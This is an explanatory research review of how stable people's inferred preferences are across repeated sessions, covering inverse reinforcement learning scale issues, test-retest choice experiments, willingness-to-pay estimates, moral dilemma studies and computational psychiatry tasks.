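In IRL, the scale is called the rationality coefficient, and behaviour alone cannot distinguish it from the overall size of the rewards. This matters when a program learns from several people of unequal skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) models demonstrator $i$ with reward weights $\theta + \epsilon_i$ and a rationality coefficient $\beta_i$. Here $\theta$ is the true reward to be recovered, $\epsilon_i$ is the demonstrator's misjudgement of it, and $\beta_i$ measures how precisely she acts on what she believes. The program adjusts $\theta$ to match a weighted combination of everyone's behaviour that gives more weight to people with a higher $\beta_i$. It lowers $\beta_i$ when its model of demonstrator $i$ earns more reward than she did, as measured by its estimate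 of $\theta + \epsilon_i$.

The behaviour of demonstrator $i$ depends only on the product $\beta_i(\theta + \epsilon_i)$, which Beliaev and Pedarsani use in deriving their algorithm. Suppose the products for two demonstrators are (2, −1) and (1, −0.5). Both demonstrators may be judging the same reward, (2, −1), correctly, with coefficients of 1 and 0.5. Or both coefficients may be 1 and the true reward may be (1.5, −0.75), which one person overestimates and the other underestimates. If the $\epsilon_i$ can take any values, every choice of $\theta$ fits the behaviour equally well, so the estimate of $\theta$ depends on something else, such as a penalty on large misjudgements or the program's starting values. An "expertise" score from such a model is therefore weak evidence about whether two people differ in skill or in what they want.

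*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses no model of random choice. Instead, the analyst sets an upper limit on how much return each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. Each limit is a linear constraint on the reward, and the method keeps every reward that satisfies all of them. Because doubling a reward would double the loss, the method first fixes the scale by requiring each reward's values to be non-negative and add up to 1.

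The woman repeatedly chooses between two options and picks the better one 73% of the time when rested and 62% when tired. If the true rewards differ by 0.3, she loses an average of 0.27 × 0.3 ≈ 0.08 per choice when rested and 0.38 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11 when tired. If the analyst declares a limit of 0.12 on this average loss for both sessions, the true reward remains possible. A limit of 0.10 excludes it, because the tired session then allows a difference of at most 0.10 / 0.38 ≈ 0.26, and the analyst would underestimate how much she prefers the better option.

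Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards, and that a sufficiently varied group can identify the right set even if none of its members is close to optimal. They also construct datasets on which maximum-entropy IRL, with each demonstrator's rationality coefficient set from her declared limit, keeps a fixed error that their method avoids. The guarantees assume that the declared limits do not exclude the rewards the analyst is looking for. A constant reward satisfies any limit, so the analyst also needs a rule for choosing within the set.

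### What a scale-free distance hides

EPIC, STARC and the other reward distances ignore positive rescaling, so the distance between the woman's March and April rewards is 0. The regret between the optimal policies is also 0. These measures correctly show that her tastes haven't changed, but they do not capture a large difference in her behaviour. When one option is worth 4 more than another by her March weights, she picks the worse one 2% of the time in March and 12% in April. The distance is also 0 between two people who have the same reward, even if one nearly always acts on it and the other hardly does. Predicting people's choices, or deciding how much a single choice reveals about their values, requires knowing the scale as well.

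Dividing each canonicalised reward by its size removes the relative scale, but an analyst can recover it by taking the ratio of the two sizes. This ratio is 0.5 for April against March. Both fits must use the same softmax setting and the same penalty on large rewards, since a heavier penalty shrinks the estimates just as inconsistency does. Noise instead makes an estimated reward larger on average, so a person with few recorded choices can appear more consistent than she is.

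## How stable are tastes and willingness to pay when a choice experiment is repeated?

Economists who give the same people the same choice experiment twice can measure stability in three ways. They can count how many questions each respondent answers the same way, test whether the taste weights from the two sessions are equal, or compare the willingness to pay (WTP) that those weights imply. Liebe and colleagues recommend doing all three because the results often differ. In their survey about wind farms, respondents changed 41% of their answers over eleven months and a test rejected equality of the taste weights, but only one of eight WTP estimates changed significantly.

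### What a person with fixed tastes would do

Suppose a woman prefers the first of two options but, because her choices are partly random, picks it only 80% of the time. She picks it in both sessions with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and picks the other option in both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Her answers match only 68% of the time, although her tastes have not changed at all. In general, the expected match rate is the sum of the squared choice probabilities:

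$$m = \sum_j P(j)^2$$

If she picks her favourite 90% of the time, $m$ is 82%. If she has three options and picks them 75%, 15% and 10% of the time, $m$ is about 60%.

An analyst can calculate $m$ from a fitted model. In an example question from the wind-farm survey, Programme B offered small farms 1,100 metres from houses for six euros a month, with a 5% loss of red kites, a bird of prey. Programme C offered large farms 1,500 metres away for one euro a month, with a 10% loss. The weights from the first session predict that 63% of the people who chose B or C would pick C, and that people would repeat their choice between the two only 53% of the time. Across all questions, respondents who chose B or C in both sessions chose the same one 68% of the time. Other questions may have been less evenly balanced, but these figures give no sign that tastes changed.

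The formula assumes that the random part of each choice is new every time. If a choice looks random only because the analyst left out something lasting, such as a respondent's attachment to a particular view, the respondent will tend to repeat that choice and the match rate will exceed $m$.

Many studies also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

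Here $p_o$ is the observed match rate and $p_c$ is the match rate expected if the answers in the two sessions were unrelated. In the wind-farm survey, the three programmes received 37%, 35% and 27% of choices in the first session and 35%, 37% and 28% in the second. Multiplying each programme's two shares and adding the products gives $p_c = 0.34$, so kappa is (0.59 − 0.34) / 0.66 = 0.38.

Kappa can be low even when tastes are perfectly stable, because people choose with some randomness. If two options are equally popular overall and every respondent has a fixed favourite that she picks 80% of the time, she makes the same choice in both rounds 68% of the time, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.36. This is "fair" agreement on the benchmarks that Liebe and colleagues use. If everyone picks her favourite 90% of the time, kappa is 0.64, which is "substantial" agreement.

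### How often people repeat a choice

Several retests come from health research. Skjoldborg, Lauridsen and Junker interviewed Danish rheumatoid arthritis patients three times over four months, asking them to choose between two treatments that differed in six attributes (*Reliability of the Discrete Choice Experiment at the Input and Output Level*). Gamper, Holzner and colleagues asked German and French adults 16 questions about health states that varied in 11 attributes (*Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*). Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues presented seven pairs of health states to people in Indonesia (*Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-5L Valuation Techniques*).

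Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, surveyed 1,000 people in Switzerland about removing traces of drugs, pesticides and other chemicals from waste water. Each of six questions offered two policies and the option of no change. The policies differed in the risk to the environment, whether they covered the canton or the whole country, how soon scientists would understand the health effects, and the increase in the annual water bill. Of these respondents, 304 answered again after six months and 245 after two years, and 131 took part all three times.

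In most of these surveys people don't have to buy what they choose, but Mørkbak and Olsen used real purchases in *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*. In each session, 25 people in Copenhagen made 12 choices between two bags of apples and a cheap standard bag. The bags differed in production method, origin, colour, taste and price. A random draw then selected one of the 12 questions, and everyone had to buy the bag they had chosen.

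The last column of the table shows how often a respondent with fixed tastes would have to pick her favourite option to produce each match rate. The calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard and, where there are three options, that she picks the other two equally often.

| Study | Interval | People | Options | Identical choices | Equivalent rate of picking the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
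| Mørkbak and Olsen | 2 weeks | 25 | 3 | 79% | 88% |
| Purba and colleagues | 2 weeks | 226 | 2 | 73% | 84% |
| Gamper and colleagues, Germany | 4–6 weeks | 300 | 2 | 80% | 89% |
| Gamper and colleagues, France | 4–6 weeks | 305 | 2 | 71% | 82% |
| Skjoldborg and colleagues | Up to 4 months | 145 | 2 | 79% | 88% |
| Brouwer and colleagues | 6 months | 131 | 3 | 63% | 77% |
| Liebe and colleagues | 11 months | 172 | 3 | 59% | 74% |
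| Brouwer and colleagues | 2 years | 131 | 3 | 59% | 75% |

Ordinary inconsistency could therefore explain all these match rates. Repeating a question within a single survey measures that inconsistency directly, because tastes have little time to change. Brouwer and colleagues secretly repeated the first question for 250 respondents, and 80% gave the same answer. After six months, the match rate for the first question was 66%, so more than half of the mismatches would have appeared within minutes. The rest could come from changed tastes, or from people remembering their answer within the survey and forgetting it later. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, only 57.9% of answers to a repeated question matched, lower than any rate in the table.

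The arthritis patients repeated 1,316 of 1,661 choices, or 79%, in the second interview. If $m$ is the share repeated, tastes are fixed and each question has two options, then $(3m-1)/2m$ of the repeated choices should match again in a third interview, even if some questions are harder than others. That gives 87% here. The actual figure was 818 of 998, or 82%, so tastes may have changed slightly. But Liebe and colleagues cite 76% and 87% for the same study. If those percentages measure the same things, the predicted share is 84%, and the 87% observed in the third interview is slightly above it.

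Some people are much steadier than others. In the wind-farm survey, 20% of respondents repeated all five choices and 6% repeated none. If everyone had the same 59% chance of repeating each choice, these figures would be about 7% and 1%. Many of the changes were mild, since 40% were between the two programmes that restricted wind power at a cost.

In *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh gave respondents a harder task, asking visitors to New Zealand's Coromandel Peninsula to rank six possible futures for a beach. These differed in erosion protection, building on the headland and household taxes. Of the 1,059 people in the first round, 387 completed two further rounds at three-month intervals. Only 29% of the options kept the same rank in the second round, compared with 17% expected from random rankings (kappa = 0.15). First choices were more stable,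 with respondents repeating them 42% of the time. An option typically moved by one place, compared with two expected by chance.

### Whether the taste weights change

Comparing taste weights allows for random choice, because the same weights can produce different answers. Brouwer and colleagues compared the surveys with the Swait–Louviere test, which allows for a change in scale. They could not reject equal weights in four of five comparisons. They did reject them over the first six months for the 131 people who took part in every survey (p = 0.026), but not for the same people over the full two years. About 40% of individual answers had changed, without a detectable change in average tastes.

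The wind-farm survey is harder to interpret. Liebe and colleagues decisively rejected the hypothesis that the weights were equal across sessions, yet no single weight changed by more than about 1.8 standard errors, treating the sessions as independent. Their estimate of how much people differ in their general readiness to pay for restrictions on wind power was 3.8 in the first session and 4.5 in the second, but only 2.9 when they pooled the sessions. A pooled estimate would normally lie between the other two, but it can fall below both if the model gives each person one fixed readiness to pay and people's readiness shifts between sessions. The test may therefore have detected individuals moving in opposite directions rather than a change in average tastes.

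Matthews and colleagues also rejected equal weights across the three rounds, with a statistic of 121 even after allowing for scale. Among the 180 people who had said in the first round that they would definitely or probably make the same choice in real life, the statistic was 26, close to the 28 expected on average from chance alone. If these people had been as changeable as the rest, the smaller sample would have lowered the statistic only to about 70, so sample size alone cannot explain the result.

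The two health surveys estimated how good or bad people consider each state of health, not their willingness to pay. Gamper and colleagues found intraclass correlations above 0.79 between the values of health states at test and retest, although average values differed by 0.08 in Germany and 0.05 in France. Purba and colleagues found that the relative importance of different aspects of health shifted in two weeks. It stayed the same when the same people answered time trade-off questions, which ask how many years of life they would give up to avoid a health state.

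The clearest evidence of changed tastes comes from a survey repeated during the first COVID-19 lockdown. In *Stability of Stated Preferences*, Luyten and Kessels (2023) asked people in Flanders to choose ten times between two vaccination programmes competing for public money. They ran the survey in December 2019 and again in April 2020, and 612 people gave usable answers both times. The weight on preventable deaths fell from 0.92 to 0.64, while the weights on eradicating the disease and on being certain that the vaccine works each rose by about 15%. A change in scale alone would have moved all the weights in the same direction.

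The fall in the weight on deaths was the only change that appeared in every model Luyten and Kessels fitted. They had expected people to care more about deaths in an emergency, and speculate that daily news of the death toll had made people less sensitive to deaths. Nobody repeated the survey over a similar period in ordinary times, so some of the change may be unrelated to the pandemic.

### Whether willingness to pay changes

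Estimated WTP for moving turbines from 750 to 1,500 metres away from houses fell from 1.90 to 0.93 euros a month, the only significant change in WTP for wind farms. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three, so this result is weak evidence of change.

Brouwer and colleagues used people's choices to estimate WTP for a policy that would lower the environmental risk throughout Switzerland. After the choice questions, they also asked respondents directly for the most they would pay for that policy. The table shows average WTP in Swiss francs per household per year for people who took part in all three surveys.

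| | First survey | After 6 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From choices (131 people) | 102.7 | 76.7 | 86.8 |
| Direct question (69 people) | 103.0 | 95.9 | 84.1 |

Brouwer and colleagues found significant changes in the choice-based values but not in the direct answers, and concluded that only the direct answers were stable. But over two years the direct answers fell by 18%, more than the 15% fall in the choice-based values.

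The changes in the choice-based estimates are also less certain than the reported tests suggest. Between the two retests, the estimate rose by 10 francs, with a reported p-value of 0.001. Each estimate has a standard error of about 14 francs, so if they were independent, the change would be half its standard error. Estimates from the same people are correlated, but the correlation would have to be about 0.93 for the change to be significant even at the 5% level. The direction of change also depends on the sample. WTP rose from 106 to 141 francs among all 304 people who took part in the first retest, but it fell among the 131 who later returned.

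The direct answers may have been stable partly because of the survey itself. They tended to follow the price of the option the respondent chose in the last choice question, and each respondent saw the same prices every time. In the third survey, half the respondents answered the direct question before making any choices, and their average was 157 francs, compared with 95 for those who answered it afterwards.

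van der Pol, Watson and Boyers (2024), in *Stability of Willingness to Pay*, offer stronger evidence that an average can be stable. They asked 909 regular dental patients in Britain how much they would pay to have their teeth scaled and polished. The patients ticked an amount on a card at the start of a clinical trial and again after one, two and three years. Average WTP was about £20 and did not change significantly. The analysis was precise enough to pick up a rise of £0.94 within one of the trial's three treatment groups, so it would probably have detected a change of 5% in the whole sample.

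Individual patients' answers still varied considerably. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) describes a similar pattern in repeated choices between lotteries, where many individuals switched but the majority preference changed for only 4 of 91 pairs. A stable average can help decide whether a public service is worth its cost, but it does not show that one session is enough to learn what a particular person would pay.

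### When "no significant difference" means little

In the apple experiment, estimated WTP for red apples rose from 41 to 74 kroner, which Mørkbak and Olsen report as no significant change. The standard errors were 23 and 43 kroner, so only a change of more than about 95 kroner would have been significant. That is more than twice the price of the most expensive bag, 45 kroner, so the result is very weak evidence that WTP was stable. The change in taste weights was close to significant, with a test statistic of 16.5 against a critical value of 18.3.

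Overlapping confidence intervals are similarly weak evidence of stability. Skjoldborg and colleagues cite such overlap as a sign that WTP for arthritis treatment was reliable. Matthews and colleagues describe an earlier study of natural areas that reported "very good agreement" because the intervals overlapped, although average WTP for some attributes had changed by between −527% and +160%.

A test can also indicate a change that the data don't support. In the beach survey, the 90% interval for WTP for restoring dunes ran from −132 to 307 dollars in the first round and from −89 to 153 in the second. Matthews and colleagues simulated draws from these wide distributions and found a highly significant difference between the two sets of draws. But simulating more draws can make any difference significant. They used as many draws as there were respondents, so the smaller group of confident respondents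 was bound to show fewer significant differences.

In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show that how often stable preferences are rejected depends heavily on the test. They compared people's choices between lotteries with the values people put on them, which should agree if preferences are stable. Using only group totals from 424 experiments, they could reject stable preferences in 12%. When they linked each person's choices to that person's valuations and assumed that tastes and noise were normally distributed, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings of the same data. They caution that any rejection may reflect a wrong assumption about noise or about differences between people.

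To show that WTP is stable, a researcher should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, then check whether the confidence interval for the change excludes changes that large. The direct answers in the Swiss survey fell by 19 francs over two years. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 53 francs to a rise of 16, which includes both no change and a fall of half.

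### What predicts stability

The interval between sessions matters less than one might expect. In the Swiss survey, the match rate fell from 80% within minutes to 63% after six months, but only to 59% after two years. Comparing studies is less informative because those with short intervals also tended to offer fewer options or more familiar goods. Memory could inflate the match rate after a short interval, but it seems to have had little effect in the apple experiment. After two weeks, 68% of the buyers did not know whether they had changed any answers, and the few who thought they had changed some still repeated 83% of their choices.

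People repeat easy choices more often. Mørkbak and Olsen found that buyers were more likely to choose the same option again when the gap in estimated value between it and the next best was larger. The logit model predicts this for people with fixed tastes. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) likewise reports that people's answers were less stable for moral dilemmas they found difficult. In the Swiss survey, the difference between options strongly predicted repetition after six months but not after two years. Brouwer and colleagues attribute this to learning. But their measure of difference adds up the gaps on all attributes without weighting them by how much each attribute matters to people, so it is a rough guide to difficulty.

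In both the Swiss and the beach surveys, respondents who said they were more certain of their choices were more likely to repeat them. Certainty made no clear difference in the apple experiment, but its sample of 25 people could easily have been too small to show an effect. A certainty question is easy to add and could help a researcher who has only one session identify the less dependable answers.

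Practice has not reliably made people more consistent. Under the discovered preference hypothesis, people answer unfamiliar questions impulsively at first and become more consistent as they learn what they want. A rival view is that they construct a preference each time someone asks. In the beach survey, rankings from the second and third rounds matched no better than those from the first and second. Matthews and colleagues take this as support for the rival view, but add that respondents never experienced the consequences of their choices and so had little to learn from. Liebe and colleagues report 14% less random variation in their retest and suggest a weak learning effect, but allowing for this improved their model's log-likelihood by only 0.18, far too little to be significant.

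Ordinary changes in circumstances have had little effect on the stability of preferences. Between the two wind-farm sessions, 25% of respondents saw their finances change and 17% felt affected by the 2008 financial crisis, but neither group was noticeably less consistent. Luyten and Kessels cite three studies that found stable preferences through a heatwave, an economic crisis and the first wave of COVID-19. Their own result may differ because the pandemic was directly relevant to the choices in their survey.

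How researchers ask the questions also affects how stable the answers are. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* compares two ways of measuring what people value in life. The researchers repeated the questions within minutes, since such values normally take years to change. Picking the best and worst items from a set gave more reliable results than ranking the items, so some of the instability in other surveys may come from the question format.

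## Do values inferred from other tasks hold from one session to the next?

Economists often repeat their choice experiments, but nobody seems to have run full IRL on the same people's planned behaviour in two separate sessions. The closest study is Bondade (2026), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable and Reliable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease*, which applied maximum-entropy IRL to recordings of people typing freely for about five minutes. The model treats each interval between keystrokes as a choice among five lengths and estimates each person's weight on speed. For 31 people who typed in two sessions, weeks or months apart, this weight had an ICC of 0.90.

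The model covers only one keystroke at a time, so it is an ordinary logit, as Bondade acknowledges. The weight also probably doesn't measure what anyone wants. About 73% of the 85 typists in the dataset, including some healthy people, appeared to prefer slower keystrokes. Among the 42 with Parkinson's disease, those with worse motor symptoms appeared to prefer slower keystrokes more strongly. A simpler explanation is that the weight measures how fast people can type, which differs greatly between people and changes little in a few weeks.

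Even an ICC of 0.90 leaves a lot of uncertainty about one person. Bondade estimates that a person's weight must change by 1.2 units before the change can be distinguished from measurement error. The reported error and ICC imply a standard deviation across people of about 1.4, so a typist could move most of the way from average to unusually slow without a detectable change.

### Which patient should get the kidney?

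Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied values more directly by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and each patient had eight attributes, including years of life gained, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid responses in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart.

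Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the attributes shuffled. In one, the first patient has two dependants, would gain 10 years of life and has no convictions. The second has four dependants and would gain 15 years, but has two convictions for violent crime. On average, participants departed from their own most frequent choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Answers were most consistent when seven of the eight attributes favoured the same patient.

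The smaller study that preceded this one, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people and then another 82 for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on comparisons that divided opinion. Accidental choices explain little of this instability. When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, people in the second group departed from their usual answer only about 1% of the time. They were also asked to confirm each choice, and they went back and changed fewer than 2% of their answers to the repeated comparisons.

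These percentages come from a more lenient measure than the match rates in choice experiments, so they look better. Departing from the usual answer 20% of the time corresponds to a match rate of only 68%, and departing from it 6% of the time corresponds to 89%. The match rates of 71% to 80% in the previous section's two-option health surveys fall within this range. With few repetitions, even random answers stay well below a 50% departure rate on average. Over six showings, a person who tossed a coin each time would depart from her more frequent answer an average of only 34% of the time.

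### Could noise produce the same results?

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are not just random noise, because people changed their answers more often on comparisons that were difficult for them. But the softmax rule predicts the same pattern for people with fixed values. The researchers' measure of difficulty also strengthens the link between difficulty and changed answers. They fit a logit to each person's other answers and use it to calculate the gap in value between the two patients. A logit gives an inconsistent person small weights, so every comparison looks difficult for her.

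In their second test, the researchers checked whether the weights themselves changed. They fitted a separate logistic model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They then used each pair of a person's models to predict 10,000 random comparisons, and measured agreement between the two sets of predictions with a version of Cohen's kappa. Agreement fell slightly as the time between the sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

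To interpret the level of agreement, a reader needs to know how well two such models would agree if the person's values never changed. A rough calculation is possible with the standard large-sample formula for errors in a logit, assuming eight unrelated attributes whose differences follow a normal distribution:

| How often the person picks the patient she values more | Expected agreement between two models of 60 choices each |
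|---|---|
| 91% | 0.80 |
| 84% | 0.71 |
| 73% | 0.56 |

Real models would probably agree less than this, because the formula overestimates agreement when there are only 60 choices for eight weights. Noise alone can therefore make a person's models differ, and they differ most for people whose answers are least consistent. Across participants, the stability of answers did correlate strongly with that of models, at 0.65.

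The decline in agreement over time is better evidence of real change in values, because constant noise would reduce agreement equally whether two sessions were two or eight days apart. But a correlation of −0.12 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in agreement, and people may have become more or less consistent through practice or boredom while their values stayed the same.

Each repeated comparison appeared twice per session, so the researchers could use how often answers differ within a session as a better baseline, and check whether they differ more often between sessions. The published stability scores combine within-session and between-session differences. The researchers could also simulate participants with fixed weights and run the same analysis on them.

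### Four kinds of participant

The researchers divided people at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important attribute |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more attributes |
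| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many attributes |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many attributes, with changing weights |

The evidence that weights changed in the last group is weaker than it appears. Keswani and colleagues report that a measure called model shift rose strongly over this group's sessions (r = 0.74). But model shift is a running total of the squared changes in the attributes' importance from each session to the next, so it can only rise, even if noise causes every change.

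Predictions were worst for the same group. When a neural network was trained on 80% of a person's answers and tested on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for those who were stable in both, and 11 points higher than for the two mixed groups. For a GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap between the least and most stable groups was only 5 points, but that model was less accurate for all four groups. These gaps do not show that values changed, because random answers are hard to predict even when the person's true values are known.

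When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, errors in the least stable group rose significantly for three of the four training sessions. But the increase was small. For networks trained on the first session, the researchers' regression implies that errors rose over the next four sessions by about 4 percentage points in the least stable group and 2 points in the most stable one. The two groups already differed by about 10 points at the start.

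### Which changes should count?

Keswani and colleagues want an AI system to follow legitimate changes in a person's values, such as those from reflection or new reasons, and to ignore changes caused by tiredness or inattention. But both kinds of change can produce the same choices. People in the two groups with stable answers used fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make their later answers the better guide to their values, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, which would make their earlier answers better.

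Participants' self-reports provide a little evidence for the shortcut. After the fifth session, participants rated how much each attribute had influenced them. The ratings of those with stable answers differed more from the fitted models than other participants' ratings did, apparently because they still reported using attributes that their choices hardly reflected. If they still believed those attributes mattered, their values may not have changed. But the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05) and did not appear when participants ranked the attributes or described their strategy in words.

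The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot show why someone's preferences changed, and that studies should also collect people's reasons. Some of the instability may arise because people work out their preferences only when asked.

### Learning rates are not rewards

Computational psychiatry supplies many more repeated measurements. Researchers in this field fit models to people's choices in simple games, hoping that the estimates will help to diagnose mental disorders or track their treatment. In a typical game, a player chooses repeatedly between two pictures and learns from wins and losses which one pays better. The usual model updates her estimate $Q$ of an option's value after each outcome $r$:

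$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far one outcome moves the estimate. If two players start with an estimate of 0 and each win 1 point, the one with a learning rate of 0.1 raises her estimate to 0.1 and the one with a rate of 0.5 raises hers to 0.5. They may then choose differently even if they value points equally, so a learning rate describes how someone forms beliefs rather than what she values.

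Reward sensitivity is closer to the taste weights of a choice experiment. It multiplies $Q$ in the softmax rule, so a player with a higher sensitivity responds more strongly to the same difference in points. But, like a taste weight, it cannot be separated from scale. Neuser, Kühnel and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* that their reward sensitivity also captures how random the choices are. Weights that trade effort or punishment against reward resemble taste weights more closely.

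Schaaf and colleagues tested people on two common games, each played in two sessions five weeks apart. In the first game, 69 people learned which of two pictures was more likely to win or lose a dollar. In the second, 47 people chose between a circle and a square, and the better shape changed from time to time. They also simulated players whose parameters stayed the same across sessions, using the same number of trials. The table gives the ICCs for a model with separate learning rates for gains and losses, fitted with a method that uses data from the whole group to steady each person's estimates.

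| Game | Parameter | Real players | Simulated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | Scale | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| | Learning rate for gains | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| | Learning rate for losses | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Changing shapes | Scale | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| | Learning rate for gains | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| | Learning rate for losses | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The simulated players provide a baseline, which the kidney study lacks. Limited data can explain why the simulated players' ICCs are below 1, but not why the real players' ICCs are so much lower. Schaaf and colleagues conclude that people's learning itself varied between sessions. Mood may explain some of this variation, because in the first game, players who felt stressed had higher learning rates for losses and happier players had lower ones.

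The simulation may exaggerate the gap. It drew the players' parameters from a distribution based on estimates for real players. Those estimates vary more than the true values because they include error, and more variation between people raises the ICC. The simulated players also followed the model exactly, whereas a real player may stop learning halfway through and stick with one picture. A simple count of how often players repeated a choice after a win had an ICC of 0.53 in the first game and 0.62 in the second, far above the ICCs of the learning rates for gains.

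Neuser and colleagues collected many more sessions per person. In their smartphone game, players tried to find the more effective of two medicines. They could play up to 31 rounds of 150 choices, with at least two hours between rounds. Among 384 people who completed ten or more rounds, reward sensitivity had an ICC of 0.34. Players' ratings of their happiness and stress before each round had ICCs of 0.40 and 0.46, so reward sensitivity was no more stable than mood. Over the first seven rounds or so, estimates from a single round predicted a player's average increasingly well, then levelled off.

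### The average can change while people keep their places

Between sessions, the average estimate can change while people keep the same rank order, or stay the same while their order changes. Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025) found a large change in the average in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*. Their 103 players saw robots on a conveyor belt and learned by trial and error which ones to repair by pressing a key and which to leave alone. Players could win points on some robots and lose points on others, so the researchers could estimate sensitivity to reward and punishment separately.

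Both sensitivities nearly tripled between the first session and the second, three days later, and then levelled off. It is more likely that players had learned to work out some answers by elimination than that they cared almost three times as much about points. Elimination was possible because every robot that needed repair had a counterpart that didn't. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to nearly 100%. A change in scale would also increase both sensitivities by about the same factor.

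People's rank order nevertheless stayed similar, with an average rank correlation across pairs of sessions of 0.90 for reward sensitivity and 0.97 for punishment sensitivity. The ICC for reward sensitivity was 0.87 because Zorowitz and colleagues used a version that ignores shifts affecting everyone. Their figures may be somewhat too high because they estimated the sessions jointly, so each session's data influenced the estimates for the others. Three earlier studies of the same kind of task found correlations between 0.10 and 0.50 for various measures.

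In a second experiment, 110 people played a version with 24 robots instead of 8 and no guaranteed counterparts. Average sensitivities rose much less, and the rank correlations were 0.98 for reward and 0.95 for punishment. Among the bias measures, the one for how readily players pressed the key when they could win points improved most, from 0.40 to 0.71. For studies that need stable estimates, the researchers suggest a practice session before the first real one.

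*Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* found the opposite pattern. It analysed data from 67 healthy volunteers who visited twice, four weeks apart. They rated everyday efforts, punishments and rewards, such as climbing five flights of stairs, being laughed at or getting a chocolate cookie. They also chose between items of the same kind and said whether they would accept one item in exchange for another, such as an effort for a reward. A single model used all the answers to estimate how each person valued every item. In a separate task, 58 of the volunteers squeezed a handgrip for imaginary prizes of between one cent and 20 euros.

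| Task | Estimate | Average, first visit | Average, second visit | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | Value of efforts | −4.17 | −4.18 | 0.53 |
| | Value of punishments | −6.47 | −6.33 | 0.57 |
| | Value of rewards | 4.93 | 4.92 | 0.69 |
| Handgrip | Weight on money | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| | Cost of effort | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.41 |
| | Effect of fatigue | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

The averages for ratings and choices hardly changed, yet the ICCs show that individuals moved considerably relative to one another. In the paper's simulations, estimates correlated at about 0.9 with the known values used to generate the answers. If errors on the two visits were independent, estimates for people with fixed values would correlate between visits at about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.8. The real correlations were 0.53 for effort, 0.57 for punishment and 0.70 for reward, so limited data probably explains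 only part of the instability.

The evidence here does not support day-to-day mood or tiredness as an explanation for the rest. Changes in participants' scores on two questionnaires designed to pick up everyday fluctuations did not correlate significantly with changes in any of the estimates. For the handgrip, the best-fitting model let aversion to effort and the effect of fatigue change between visits. Neither average changed significantly, probably because some people's estimates rose while others' fell.

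People who disliked effort more in the ratings and choices were not significantly more averse to it when squeezing the handgrip (r = −0.18), and the two tasks' measures of reward were also unrelated (r = −0.11). An estimate can therefore be moderately stable within one task without generalizing to another.

A researcher tracking one person over time needs both the group's average and the ranking of people within it to stay stable between sessions. Otherwise, the effects of practice can look like a change in that person's values.

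### The same people two years later

The longest gap between sessions comes from a study of what people want from AI systems. In 2023, 1,500 people wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave and rated responses from language models. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 530 of them again in September 2025, nearly two years later. When shown their old statement, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%.

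Asking people whether they endorse their own earlier statement is a weak test of stability. They may agree with it because they recognise it as their own, and a few general sentences are consistent with many specific preferences. Although 92.0% endorsed their statement, 46.8% chose to edit it, and the average edit was about 121 characters. A stricter test would ask people to write a new statement before seeing the old one. Kirk and colleagues compared the topics of the original and updated statements and found that only one, wanting personalised guidance, had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people.

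Participants' judgements of particular conversations were much less consistent, even within a few minutes. In 2025, each person talked to four language models at once, then ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in only 68.8% of cases, where chance would give 25%. Across all four models, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the ratings and the ranking was 0.57. If there were no ties, this would mean they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Both answers came from the same sitting, so these figures indicate how much disagreement to expect even without a gap between sessions.

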